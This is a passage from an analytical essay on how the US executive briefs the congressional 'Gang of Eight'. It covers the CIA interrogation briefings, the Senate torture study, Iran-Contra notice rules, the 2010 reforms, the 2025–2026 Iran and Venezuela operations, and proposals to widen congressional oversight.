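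The CIA's list contradicts her account. According to its entry for 4 September, the briefing covered the techniques used on Abu Zubaydah, with a description of those "that had been employed". Leon Panetta, the CIA's new director and a former Democratic congressman, told staff in a message that records from September 2002 indicated that CIA officers had "briefed truthfully". JURIST's *CIA director says agency did not mislead Congress on interrogation techniques* (2009) quotes the message.

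Panetta had been more careful when he sent Congress the list. In his covering letter, quoted in emptywheel's *CIA Lying to ABC about Torture Again* (2009), he wrote that the information came from memoranda written at the time and from notes of people's best recollections. He left the House committee to decide whether it was an accurate summary, and offered to let its staff read the memoranda at the CIA. According to PolitiFact, he also acknowledged that accounts of the meeting with Goss and Pelosi differed.

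The CIA's entry also does not name the techniques that the briefers described, and the list first mentions waterboarding in the entry for 4 February 2003. Officers could therefore have told Goss and Pelosi about some of what interrogators had done to Abu Zubaydah and left out the worst of it. Such a briefing would have been misleading, but it would fit the wording of the entry and much of Pelosi's account.

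In *The Washington Post* in April 2009, Goss recalled that the four committee leaders had understood what the CIA was doing and had supported it. He was astonished that colleagues now claimed not to have realized that the techniques "were to actually be employed". That phrase refers to future use, so Goss contradicts Pelosi less directly than people usually assume. He disputes her grasp of what was coming more clearly than he disputes her claim that the briefers spoke only of the future. Goss had run the CIA from 2004 to 2006, while the program continued, so he had as much reason as Pelosi to remember the meeting in a way that suited him.

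Even if Pelosi's account is right, it is only a partial defense. She knew in September 2002 that the CIA might use these techniques. Emptywheel's *Did the White House Review CIA's Records on Congressional Briefings* (2010) reports that her aide Michael Sheehy, whom the CIA lists at the September briefing, also attended the House briefing of February 2003 and told her about it. After that she could no longer have believed that the CIA was merely considering the techniques.

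A memorandum written soon after the meeting would ordinarily be better evidence than anyone's memory seven years later. But its author worked for the CIA, whose candor was in question, and no recording or agreed minutes exist to check it against.

### Graham's notebooks

Bob Graham, the Florida Democrat who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, was well known for recording his days in small spiral notebooks. When he heard claims in 2009 that all the committees' leaders had been fully briefed, he asked the CIA for the dates of his own briefings. He told C-SPAN, in an interview that Crooks and Liars transcribed, that the agency gave him two dates in April 2002 and two in September. He said his notebooks showed no briefing on three of those four days, and that the CIA agreed its records were wrong.

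The list that the CIA sent to Congress therefore shows only one briefing for Graham, on 27 September. The correction mattered because the April dates fell before the Justice Department had approved anything. Without it, the CIA could have claimed that the chairman of an intelligence committee knew about the interrogations before interrogators began using the approved techniques.

Graham's notebooks cannot show what he heard on 27 September because he could not take notes at the briefing, according to an interview reposted by Greek Forensics Community (2009). He said only that he did not recall anyone discussing waterboarding, and he may have forgotten. The CIA's list includes Alfred Cumming as the aide who attended with him. Cumming later wrote the Congressional Research Service memorandum that questioned the legality of the surveillance briefings, but the public dispute does not include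 any account from him of the 27 September briefing.

Graham's conduct that autumn suggests he heard something that worried him. The Senate study found that he asked the CIA for more information and that the agency did not respond, noting internally that he would leave the committee in January. He also wanted the committee to make its own assessment of the interrogations. emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010) quotes a CIA memorandum in which Stan Moskowitz, the agency's head of congressional affairs, records discussing this proposal with Roberts, Graham's successor, on 4 February 2003. Moskowitz discouraged it, and Roberts dropped it. The memorandum refers to an assessment of "enhanced interrogation", which is hard to reconcile with Graham's memory of hearing nothing on the subject, although the wording is Moskowitz's.

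The published list contains other mistakes. It places Goss among the House committee's members at a briefing on 8 March 2005, when he was running the CIA. The Washington Times (2009) reported that David Obey, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, had found an error in the record of a 2006 briefing and wanted it corrected. Emptywheel's *The CIA's Comedy of Briefing List Errors* counts at least seven faulty entries, plus seven more for which the agency could not supply full details.

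The same tally includes an objection to the list's use of "enhanced interrogation techniques" for 2002 and 2003, because the CIA did not adopt the term until 2004. This would suggest that somebody summarized the early briefings later, using newer terms. But Harman wrote of "enhanced techniques" in February 2003, days after her briefing, so at least part of the wording was in use before 2004. The errors show that the list is not reliable enough to treat as minutes, but they do not show that the CIA invented the list's account of 4 September.

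### Harman's letter of February 2003

Jane Harman had been the House committee's senior Democrat for only a few weeks when the CIA briefed her and Goss on 5 February 2003. The agency's general counsel, Scott Muller, told them that government lawyers had found the techniques lawful. He also said the agency had videotaped Abu Zubaydah and planned to destroy the tape once its inspector general finished an inquiry.

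Harman wrote to Muller five days later. *Harman Releases Declassified Letter to CIA on Potential Destruction of Interrogation Videotape* (Office of Congresswoman Jane Harman, 2008) reprints the letter and his reply. She accepted that lawyers had reviewed the techniques, but said what she had heard raised "profound policy questions" and asked whether anyone had examined those as rigorously. She also asked whether the most senior White House officials had decided that the practices were consistent with American principles, and whether the president had approved them. She urged the CIA to keep the tape because it would be "the best proof that the written record is accurate" if anyone later questioned that record.

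Harman's letter is the clearest written objection by any of the members briefed in the program's first years, but it is narrower than people sometimes suggest. She objected to destroying the tape. She asked pointed questions about the interrogations but did not ask the CIA to stop them. Like Rockefeller in his letter to Cheney five months later, she put her doubts in writing to an official.

The CIA consulted the White House about how to answer Harman, according to emptywheel's *CIA Met with White House about How to Respond* (2009). Muller's reply of 28 February consisted of one paragraph and a polite remark. He repeated that executive branch lawyers thought the techniques lawful and declined to discuss policy, except to say it was "fair to assume" that the executive branch had addressed it. He did not mention the tape. He also seems to say that the CIA had told Harman about the legal review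 the previous September, when Pelosi still held the post Harman later took.

Harman had asked Muller about presidential approval, which would make the president answerable for the program, but Muller did not answer that question. Accounts conflict over when Bush learned of the specific techniques. The Senate study found that, according to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed him on them before April 2006. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he learned of them in 2002, before interrogators used them. Chambliss and colleagues describe the CIA's records as contradictory: one chronology lists a meeting with the president about Abu Zubaydah's interrogation on 1 August 2002, while another records that the CIA learned on 31 July that nobody would brief him. George Tenet, then CIA director, told the inspector general that he had never spoken to Bush about the techniques.

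The CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes in 2005. Rockefeller, in *Additional Views*, attached to the Senate study, says that the agency did so against the explicit direction of the White House and the director of national intelligence. Harman learned of the destruction in December 2007, when Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, disclosed it. Harman (2007), in *Rep. Harman Calls On Her Letter To CIA To Be Declassified*, said that secrecy had kept her from mentioning the matter publicly. She also said that the CIA had never responded to her letter, which was wrong, unless she meant that Muller had not responded about the tapes. She remembered a document she had written herself imperfectly after nearly five years, which is a reason for caution about everyone else's memories of conversations.

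According to emptywheel's account of records released in 2010, the CIA drew up a one-page table of "Congressional Assent" to destroying the tapes. The table included a memorandum recording that Roberts had assented at his briefing in February 2003. It also included Harman's letter, although she had written it to object.

Harman took what other steps she could without revealing the program. At later restricted briefings she kept asking for the Justice Department's legal opinions, but she never received them. In 2005 she publicly urged Bush to negotiate a legal framework with Congress, and that October she introduced a bill against torture and cruel treatment of anyone in American custody. Other members could vote on the bill without knowing about the program that had prompted it.

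### What the Senate study found

The Senate committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to investigate the program. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA material, and the committee published a summary and 20 findings in December 2014. In the sixth finding, the committee concluded that the CIA "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight. It cited the CIA's late first briefing, its failure to respond to Graham, its refusal to give documents to the full committee in 2006 and its refusal to answer other members' questions about interrogation before September 2006.

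The study also concludes that much of what members did hear was wrong. It found inaccuracies in the early briefings for the committee's leaders and in those for the full committee from 2006, including false descriptions of how interrogators used the techniques and what they learned. Interrogators kept some prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, and waterboarding once left Abu Zubaydah completely unresponsive. The staff examined 20 of the CIA's most prominent examples of the program's success and found all 20 wrong in fundamental respects.

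The finding most relevant to consent is that officials later cited the briefings as a sign of congressional support. After several senators had criticized the program and written to Hayden about it, he told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program", not the CIA's or the president's. The CIA also gave the Justice Department inaccurate information about senators' views. A July 2007 Justice Department opinion then counted briefed members' lack of objections in the program's favor, although Senator John McCain had told the CIA that he considered waterboarding torture.

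Rockefeller says he foresaw this use of the briefings. In his additional views, he calls them a "box checking exercise" that let the administration claim it had fully briefed Congress, and he recalls that they provided little or no insight into the program. This is first-hand evidence, but he wrote it in 2014, after years of defending his own record.

### The CIA's reply and the Republican dissent

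John Brennan, the CIA's director in 2014, accepted that the agency had made mistakes, but in Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014) he denied that it had "systematically and intentionally" misled Congress, the executive branch or the public. The CIA's formal response, which Chambliss and colleagues quote, argued that such a deception would have required a years-long conspiracy involving three former directors, but conceded that some statements to overseers had been wrong. Stephen Preston, the CIA's general counsel, conceded more in 2013. Senator Mark Udall quotes him as telling the Senate that briefings to the committee had included "inaccurate information" and that the agency's efforts "fell well short" of its current standards.

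The CIA and the committee's majority therefore disagree mainly about intent and the extent of the errors. Intent matters in deciding whom to punish, but much less in deciding whether the leaders consented, because a false briefing leaves a member equally misinformed whether the briefer lied or was mistaken.

Chambliss and colleagues criticize the study's method. The staff interviewed no CIA officers, at first because officers were unlikely to talk during a criminal investigation. The dissenters say the committee could still have called witnesses after the Justice Department closed the case. They argue that without transcripts or interviews, nobody can document how much the CIA told the committee's leaders. This argument is strong, especially for the restricted briefings of 2002 and 2003. The study did use interviews conducted by the CIA's inspector general and historians, but participants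 who never wrote down what they said in the briefings could have explained it only if someone asked them.

If the record is too thin to prove that officers misled the leaders, it can't support the claim that the leaders agreed either, because it doesn't show that officers told them enough to agree to anything.

The dissenters partly correct the study's account of access to documents. In January 2006 the executive branch refused the full committee access to more than 100 documents that Rockefeller had requested, but it said that the committee's leaders and staff directors could read them at any time. Rockefeller could therefore have read them himself, but he could not have shown them to the other members, whose votes he would have needed to act on them.

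The dissenters also cite more than 35 briefings for senators and staff and more than 30 for House members and staff between 2002 and 2008. As with the surveillance program, these counts include both briefings given while the interrogation program was secret and those given after Bush announced it.

### Covert action or intelligence collection?

In 2009, seven years after the first briefing, two intelligence chiefs disagreed about which law had governed it, according to Secrecy News (2009), a newsletter on government secrecy. Dennis Blair, Obama's nominee for director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that the detention and interrogation program was not covert action, so officials should not have limited notice to the Gang of Eight. Hayden said in an interview that April that the program "began life as a covert action". Panetta, in written answers before his confirmation,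 said that the Terrorist Surveillance Program had not been covert action but gave no view on the CIA program. Both Panetta and Blair noted that they had not yet seen the classified material.

The definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and the CIA interrogated prisoners to learn about plots. But secretly holding people in foreign prisons looks more like covert action, and Bush had authorized that part in a covert action order. The Senate study and the Republican dissent both call the program covert action, though they disagree on most other points. Hayden was probably right about how the government had classified the program, though after September 2006 the American role was no longer hidden.

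Neither view justifies telling only four people. If Blair was right, the statutory exception for covert action did not apply, and officials had only the "due regard" clause to rely on, as they had with the surveillance program. If Hayden was right, the law allowed officials to limit notice to eight leaders, not four. Chambliss and colleagues defend the briefings by quoting the provision on limited notice, but the passage they quote includes the party leaders as well as the committee leaders. According to the CIA's list, no majority or minority leader of either chamber was told about the techniques until Frist's briefing in October 2005. Dennis Hastert, the Speaker throughout those years, is not on the list.

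Dianne Feinstein, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, writes in her foreword to the *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that Bush's order of September 2001 neither authorized nor contemplated coercive interrogation. This contradicts a possible defense, that Bush had properly reported the order and interrogation was only a way of carrying it out. The law also required notice of any significant change or undertaking under an existing finding, and waterboarding was surely significant. If nobody in Congress heard of it beforehand, the president arguably owed the full committees an account "in a timely fashion", and four years is hard to call timely.

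### Could the four leaders have consented?

Congress had given the four members no mandate to approve the interrogation methods. It had made torture a crime, and the Justice Department's memorandum of August 2002 discussed necessity as a defense for methods that might violate that law. Four members could not privately create an exception to it, just as they could not create one to the surveillance law.

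The leaders were getting better information by 2003. If the CIA's list is accurate, Roberts heard in February how interrogators used the waterboard, and in September all four leaders saw slides comparing the approved techniques with ordinary ones. After that, it is hard to believe that any of them thought the CIA was only asking questions. But knowing a technique's name, or even how it works, is different from knowing how often interrogators used it and what it did to the prisoner. The leaders also could not test the CIA's claim that the program saved lives. The agency now says it is "unknowable" whether other methods would have produced the same information. Senator Angus King quotes this in his additional views and observes that nobody in the CIA's leadership had expressed such doubt while the program was running.

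While the CIA was refusing to answer most committee members' questions, its press office was giving reporters classified information about the program, some of it inaccurate. The officials who decided what to tell the four leaders were also trying to influence the rest of Congress through the press. In 2005, the deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center told a colleague that if the agency did not tell its story, Congress might cut its authorities and budget.

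At least some members had better access to advice than at the surveillance briefings. The CIA's list shows committee aides at most of the early meetings. Suzanne Spaulding, the former CIA lawyer who later doubted that eight members could do this work alone, joined Harman at briefings in September 2003 and July 2004. But Rockefeller says that at times he could not consult his counsel or other staff. He and the committee's vice chairman, Kit Bond, won senators access to the committee's counsel on these matters only in 2007.

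The leaders had no say in the decision to start, but they may have had some influence later. In July 2004 officials told the House leaders that the CIA was seeking renewed approval to continue, and in July 2006 Roberts and Rockefeller heard that the techniques might be revived. An objection at either meeting would have reached the CIA while the government was still deciding. The list has columns for the members, aides and briefers, but not for the members' replies.

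That omission is the record's worst failing as evidence of consent. Congress did not even require a list of who received notice until 2010. The CIA's memoranda record some replies, such as Roberts's, but the agency wrote and stored the memoranda and chose when to release them. Gonzales's notes of the March 2004 surveillance meeting have the same weakness. The CIA also destroyed its interrogation tapes, after a member had warned in writing why Congress might need them. The tapes would have let later investigators compare a briefing with the events it described, although they would not have shown what officers told Pelosi or Graham.

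Later review came slowly and mostly from the full committees. Once their members knew about the program, they responded differently from the four leaders who were supposed to have agreed to it. In December 2007, more than a year after the September 2006 briefings, House and Senate negotiators on an intelligence bill voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual. Both chambers passed the bill in February 2008, and Bush vetoed it on 8 March. The negotiators' vote does not prove what Congress would have said in 2002, because by 2007 the fear had eased and Democrats controlled both chambers.

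## When the eight were not told, and how Congress changed the rules

In January 1986, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and kept the decision from Congress. The finding he signed on 17 January cited the operation's "extreme sensitivity and security risks" and ordered the CIA's director, William Casey, not to report it to Congress until Reagan directed otherwise (Associated Press, *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale*, 1987). Two months later, Casey briefed the four intelligence committee leaders on the Stinger missiles for Afghanistan while under orders not to tell them about the missiles for Iran.

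### Arms for Iran, 1985 to 1986

Reagan's officials hoped Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon in return for the weapons. White House staff also used profits from the sales to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, after Congress had cut off military aid to them. These dealings became known as the Iran-Contra affair.

The January finding replaced an earlier one. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship anti-aircraft missiles from Israel to Iran without any finding, and in December Reagan signed one approving the shipment retroactively. His staff kept the original in a safe and made no copies. John Poindexter, by then the national security adviser, destroyed it almost a year later because it showed the United States trading arms for hostages. The CIA's first draft of the January finding included the usual instruction to report to the intelligence committees.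 Stanley Sporkin, the agency's general counsel, bracketed that instruction and wrote above it an order not to report, so officials had considered the ordinary rule before deciding against it.

The sales stayed secret until 3 November 1986, when the Lebanese magazine *Ash Shiraa* reported them, as the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022) recounts. Casey testified to the intelligence committees later that month, about ten months after the finding.

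Congress had created the eight-member briefing in 1980 for this kind of operation, but Reagan relied instead on the part of the law that let a president report afterwards "in a timely fashion".

The Justice Department defended Reagan on 17 December 1986 in *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)*. It argued that secret negotiations and intelligence operations are central to the president's power, and that reporting laws must be read to fit that power. It concluded that Reagan could keep the sales from Congress until he believed that disclosure would not interfere with their success. This makes sense for some operations, such as the rescue of the six Americans hiding in Tehran, when a careless remark in Washington might have got people killed. But only the president can say when such a deadline has passed, and it never passes if an operation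 drags on without succeeding.

### "Within a few days"

Edward Boland and Louis Stokes, Democrats who had both chaired the House Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill to require advance notice in most cases and notice within 48 hours in the rest. Opponents of the bill quoted in a White House counsel's file at the Reagan Library conceded that the administration had abused the power to withhold notice in the Iran sales, but thought that notice within 48 hours would be impossible in rare cases. The Senate passed a similar bill in 1988, but the House did not. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush pocket-vetoed a later attempt to rewrite the covert action law, mainly because it might have treated a mere request to a foreign government as covert action.

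Congress settled for less in August 1991. The new law kept the words "in a timely fashion", which the House and Senate negotiators said in their report they took to mean "within a few days". Bush had written to the House committee's chairman that he expected to give notice within a few days, and that any longer delay would rest on "authorities granted this office by the Constitution". The negotiators printed his letter and admitted that no statute could prevent a president from making such a claim. According to the Congressional Research Service, Robert Gates, whom Bush had nominated to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if notice was delayed longer than a few days.

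Neither side gave up its position. The negotiators' definition never entered the text of the law, and Bush's letter described his own intentions, which could not bind his successors. A later president who kept an operation secret for ten months would be defying the understanding stated in 1991, but could repeat the argument the Justice Department made in 1986.

The 1991 law dealt more firmly with findings, and most of its rules on them seem to address failures in the Iran sales. A White House counsel's paper at the Reagan Library had noted that no statute required a finding to be in writing, so Congress required it. Congress also barred findings from approving what agencies had already done, as Reagan's December finding did. The president now has to state whether third parties will take part, which would have covered the Israeli and private middlemen. The rules apply to every "entity" of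 the government, which is broad enough to cover the White House staff who had run much of the operation. The chairs of both committees must also receive a signed copy, so an official can no longer erase the record of a finding by destroying the copy in one safe.

All of this improves the record and may make officials more careful. But none of it lets the eight refuse, or stops a president from telling nobody beforehand.

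### The program that Leon Panetta disclosed

On 24 June 2009 Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told both intelligence committees about a counterterrorism program that the agency had kept from them since 2001. He had learned of it only the day before, four months into the job, and had stopped it. Reporters soon established that the CIA had been working on plans to send small teams abroad to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders. Panetta also told the committees that Vice President Cheney had ordered the concealment, *The New York Times* reported in July. Seven Democrats on the House committee wrote to Panetta that, by his own testimony, senior CIA officials had concealed significant actions from all members of Congress.

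Defenders of the agency answered that the program had never become fully operational, so there was nothing yet to report. Intelligence services do draw up many plans they never use, and the committees would not want to read them all. But the law also covers any "significant anticipated intelligence activity", and the CIA reportedly spent several million dollars on the program, part of it on outside contractors. It is hard to argue that an agency paying people to prepare for killings abroad does not anticipate any such activity.

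Some Democrats saw the disclosure as vindicating Nancy Pelosi in her dispute with the CIA over waterboarding. It made the agency look less candid in general, but it is not evidence of what officers told her in September 2002.

The way the committees found out is also worrying. They learned of the program because a newly elected president had appointed a new CIA director, a former congressman who thought Congress ought to know. Neither their members' questions nor any procedure had revealed it, and under a different director it might have stayed secret for longer.

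### The 2010 compromise

The House Intelligence Committee had approved a more ambitious reform that summer in its annual intelligence bill. The bill would have removed the Gang of Eight provision from the law and told each intelligence committee to write its own procedures for sensitive notifications. The committees, rather than the president, would have decided when a smaller audience was enough. A committee could, for example, have allowed its chair and senior minority member to be told of an operation first, along with two cleared lawyers, and required that the rest of the committee be told within a month.

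On 8 July 2009 the White House said that it strongly objected and that President Barack Obama's advisers would recommend a veto. Obama's own party controlled both chambers and had complained for years about restricted briefings under his predecessor. Presidents of both parties have wanted to decide who hears their secrets, so these disputes were not mainly about party.

The Senate committee kept the existing structure but tightened some of its requirements. The House eventually accepted the Senate's version, and Obama signed it on 7 October 2010. Its main additions were written reasons for limiting notice, a 180-day review, and a general description for the other committee members. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the law also added language entitling the committees to see the legal basis for a covert action. The leaders briefed on warrantless surveillance and CIA interrogation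 had badly needed that access. But the duty applies only to material that one of the committees requests, and members who have seen only a vague description may not know what to request.

These rules all apply only once a president reports something to someone. They would not have affected the program that Panetta disclosed, or the first ten months after the Iran finding, because a president who tells none of the eight makes no decision to limit notice and so has no reasons to write down. The 2010 law somewhat improved restricted briefings for the people who receive them, but presidents can still avoid giving them about as easily as before.

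Congress has made few changes to the section since. In 2014 it required presidents to prepare a written plan for responding if someone exposes a covert action.

### Three operations in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's administration treated the eight differently in each of three military operations. On 21 June 2025 Trump ordered strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war on Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

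| Leader | Iran, June 2025 | Venezuela, January 2026 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson (R), Speaker | Notified before | Spoke to officials after it began | Briefing four days before, then a call |
| John Thune (R), Senate majority leader | Notified before | Spoke to officials after it began | Same |
| Chuck Schumer (D), Senate minority leader | Called less than an hour before; officials did not name the country | No advance notice | Same |
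| Hakeem Jeffries (D), House minority leader | Officials could not reach him until after | No advance notice | Same |
| Tom Cotton (R), Senate committee | Notified before | No advance notice | Same |
| Rick Crawford (R), House committee | Notified before | No advance notice | Same |
| Mark Warner (D), Senate committee | Heard after | Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to call after it began and did not get through | Briefing, then a call the night before |
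| Jim Himes (D), House committee | Heard after | No advance notice | Briefing; the later call reportedly did not reach him |

In June 2025 the administration notified all four Republicans before the Iran strikes but only one Democrat, Schumer, whom it told almost nothing. CNN's *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats* (Ferris and Rimmer) first reported that Schumer was told after the attack. CNN corrected the story when a source conceded that officials had called him at about six in the evening. *US attacks in Iran prompt renewed push in Congress over war powers* (Jacobson, 2026) still says that only Republicans were informed, which seems to follow the uncorrected version. Himes said on television that he learned of the strikes from Twitter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*.

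Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that the president was acting under his constitutional powers and was "not obligated to call anyone". Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025) reports that she described the calls as a courtesy. Johnson said that the danger was too urgent to wait for Congress. Urgency might explain why nobody held a vote or a long briefing, and missed calls explain why Jeffries was not told beforehand. But neither explains why officials had time to tell Cotton and Crawford but not their Democratic counterparts on the same committees. When CNN asked about the calls, a White House official did not address the partisan split.

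### Venezuela and the November briefing

None of the eight had advance notice of the raid on Caracas. Schumer's spokesman told Semafor this, and Rubio did not dispute it. The administration sent key members a short notice late that Saturday morning.

Rubio and Trump gave several reasons for not telling Congress beforehand. Trump said that "Congress has a tendency to leak", according to Michigan Public's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026). According to The Washington Times (2026), Rubio told reporters that the raid was a "trigger-based mission" that depended on conditions checked night after night, so he could not have told members that it might happen within the next 15 days. He also called it a law enforcement operation, because Maduro was under indictment in an American court.

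Rubio's argument about triggers is a fair reason not to give members a time and place, but a weak reason not to tell them about the operation. A finding for a covert action seldom includes a date, yet the law requires the president to report it before the operation begins. Seven weeks later, Rubio himself briefed the eight on an attack that might or might not happen within days.

Officials' earlier statements are more troubling than their silence on the night. In early November 2025, hours before the Senate voted on a measure to block an attack on Venezuela, Rubio held a classified briefing for lawmakers. Two people who attended say he told them that the United States had no legal authority to invade and remove Maduro, and that doing so would be very risky. The Senate then narrowly defeated the measure. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, says he asked Rubio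 directly whether the military buildup would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory, and that Rubio said no. After the raid, Rubio acknowledged that he and others had planned it for months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026) reports these accounts and Rubio's reply that members had asked about an invasion and "this was not that".

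Rubio's answer may be literally defensible, and plans can change between November and January. But a senator who voted against the measure because she believed no attack was coming did not agree to the attack. Susan Collins, a Republican who had signaled she might support the measure before voting against it, said in January that Congress should have heard about the operation earlier. Congress does nothing when officials tell its leaders nothing, but false reassurance just before a vote may lead it to openly give up a power it was about to use, a failure the earlier episodes showed less plainly.

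### The briefing of 24 February 2026

Before the second attack on Iran, the administration followed the old custom much more closely. Rubio and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, briefed the eight for an hour on Tuesday 24 February, a few hours before Trump's State of the Union address. It was the first such briefing in weeks, according to NOTUS's *Gang of Eight Tries to Gauge How Close Trump Is to Military*, although Trump had been publicly threatening Iran and moving warships toward it. Members left sensing that he could attack soon. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet that Thursday.

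Thune said afterwards that officials were giving the situation a lot of thought. Schumer said the administration "has to make its case to the American people", and Jeffries questioned why action was urgent. *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (Gringlas, 2026, for NPR) reported that Rubio called all eight the night before the strikes and reached seven. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* contrasted these calls with the lack of notice before the Venezuelan raid. The armed services committees were notified only after the strikes had begun.

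This was probably consultation, if the decision was still open on the Tuesday. The quality of the information is harder to judge. News reports that week said that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned in private about the risks of attacking, but accounts of the briefing name only Rubio and Ratcliffe as speakers. If Caine was absent, the eight did not hear from the official whose doubts they most needed to weigh, much as the eight of March 2004 did not hear from the Justice Department. Warner said on 1 March, in an interview posted by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), that he had seen no intelligence that Iran was about to strike first. Rubio argued the next day that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American forces. Both statements can be true, but at least one of the eight was publicly answering a different justification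 from the one Rubio ended up giving.

On 2 March, Rubio answered complaints about Congress's role by saying "we notified the Gang of Eight". He added that no law required even that and that officials could not notify all 535 members (Common Dreams, *Rubio Suggests Trump Joined Israel's Planned Attack on Iran*, 2026). To his credit, and unlike Cheney and Gonzales, he did not claim that the eight had agreed, but he did offer notice to eight people as an answer to the complaint that Congress had not had a say. Himes, who had been entitled to all of these briefings, signed a letter in June saying that the administration had left Congress and the public "in the dark" for more than 15 weeks (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026).

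### Which law applied

Rubio was right that the covert action statute did not require him to tell the eight. Trump announced all three operations within hours, so the government was not hiding its role. The statute also has an exception for traditional military activities, which its negotiators explained in 1991 can cover secret preparations if a military commander directs them and the government intends to acknowledge the operation as a whole. Months of hidden planning for the Caracas raid could therefore fall outside the law that governs a much smaller CIA operation.

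The exception for traditional law enforcement fits Maduro's capture poorly, because the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026) describes military strikes across Venezuela that ended in an arrest. Trump had said publicly in October 2025 that he had authorized the CIA to act in Venezuela, and the covert part of any separate CIA operation there would have needed a finding and a report to Congress.

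The same kind of operation may or may not count as covert action. Navy commandos carried out the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but Panetta said afterwards that it was a covert action under the CIA's authority. The president chooses which agency is formally in charge and whether to admit the operation later, and so has considerable influence over who in Congress has a right to hear about it.

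A different law, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, covers open fighting. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress permits them to stay. Trump sent such a report on 2 March. Manes (2026), in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*, notes that the report does not address why he had not sought authorization first.

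Rubio mentioned the 48-hour report but left out another part of the resolution, which tells the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before hostilities begin. The House committee that drafted it in 1973 explained that consultation means asking members for advice while a decision is still pending. A telephone call an hour before the bombing, with no country named, does not meet that definition. Presidents have long disputed whether parts of the resolution are constitutional. The resolution also does not say which members they should consult. The eight have partly taken on that role by custom, although Congress never chose them to speak for it on war.

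No notification rule has changed because of these operations. The *U.S. Code* published in April 2026 shows no amendment to the covert action section after December 2023. Opponents of the wars focused instead on war powers votes and lost the early ones. By June 2026, four Republicans had joined Democrats to pass a measure meant to make Trump end operations in Iran, according to a video caption in *Senate bill limits president's ability to sever intelligence sharing with Israel* (Mandt, 2026). In July, the House Intelligence Committee approved an annual bill that would expand oversight authorities, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026).

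The people in the briefings are also about to change. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports that nearly three in four voters called the Iran war a major factor in their vote. Voters could judge the war because it was public. The eight will still be evenly split between the parties, but from January Democrats will chair the intelligence committees, with the power to call hearings and issue subpoenas.

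### Counsel, full access and a wider funnel

Legal scholars suggested larger changes around the time of the 2010 compromise. In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (2011), Kathleen Clark argued that members who receive restricted briefings should be able to consult congressional lawyers with security clearances. Hers is the most modest of the proposals, since it would add perhaps two or three people to the eight. It would also address Jay Rockefeller's complaint in his letter to Cheney. A competent lawyer in the Situation Room in March 2004 would surely have asked why the acting attorney general was refusing to sign, and asked to hear from him.

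Since the ban on advisers is only a custom, each chamber could adopt a version of Clark's proposal in its own rules. But officials could respond by briefing fewer people or saying less, and Congress would have to be willing to withhold money until they stopped. Even with counsel, members would understand more of what they were told but would still have no way to act on it.

Vicki Divoll, a former general counsel of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued more broadly in *The "Full Access Doctrine"* (2011) that Congress is entitled to the executive's national security information because it needs that information to do its constitutional work. If she is right, Congress can decide when briefing eight members is enough, and the House committee's 2009 bill was within its powers. The Justice Department's 1986 opinion starts instead from the president's control of secret diplomacy and intelligence.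 Courts have rarely been willing to settle these disputes, so in practice both theories serve as bargaining positions. Full access for the committees would still help more than counsel alone, since a committee can hold a vote, which a lone leader can't do.

Heidi Kitrosser, another law professor, took a middle position in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (2008). She compared the reporting laws to funnels that pass secrets from the executive to a small group in Congress. She thought that the basic idea was sound, because it allows some secrecy while keeping a check on the executive, but that the channel had become too narrow to work. As presidents have run the Gang of Eight, information mostly stops at the eight instead of passing through them.

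Congress could widen notification without telling every committee member about every operation by letting any two of the eight send a matter to the full committees without the president's permission. Most operations would never go further than the eight. But officials would know that a serious objection from two leaders would have consequences, which would give the eight something close to a power to refuse. Walter Huddleston expected the eight to have similar discretion in 1980. Of the proposals here, this one seems to offer the most benefit for the least added risk.

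None of these changes would have revealed the Iran sales or the program that Panetta disclosed, because better reporting procedures help only when a president uses them. Congress would also need some penalty for not reporting, such as a rule that funding for an unreported covert action ends after a fixed number of days.

### The risk of leaks

The standing objection to briefing members of Congress is that they leak. A raid depends on surprise, and a single leak could get the people on the helicopters killed. Members also have a motive to leak that pilots and analysts mostly lack, because a member who thinks an operation is wrong may see publicity as the only way to stop it.

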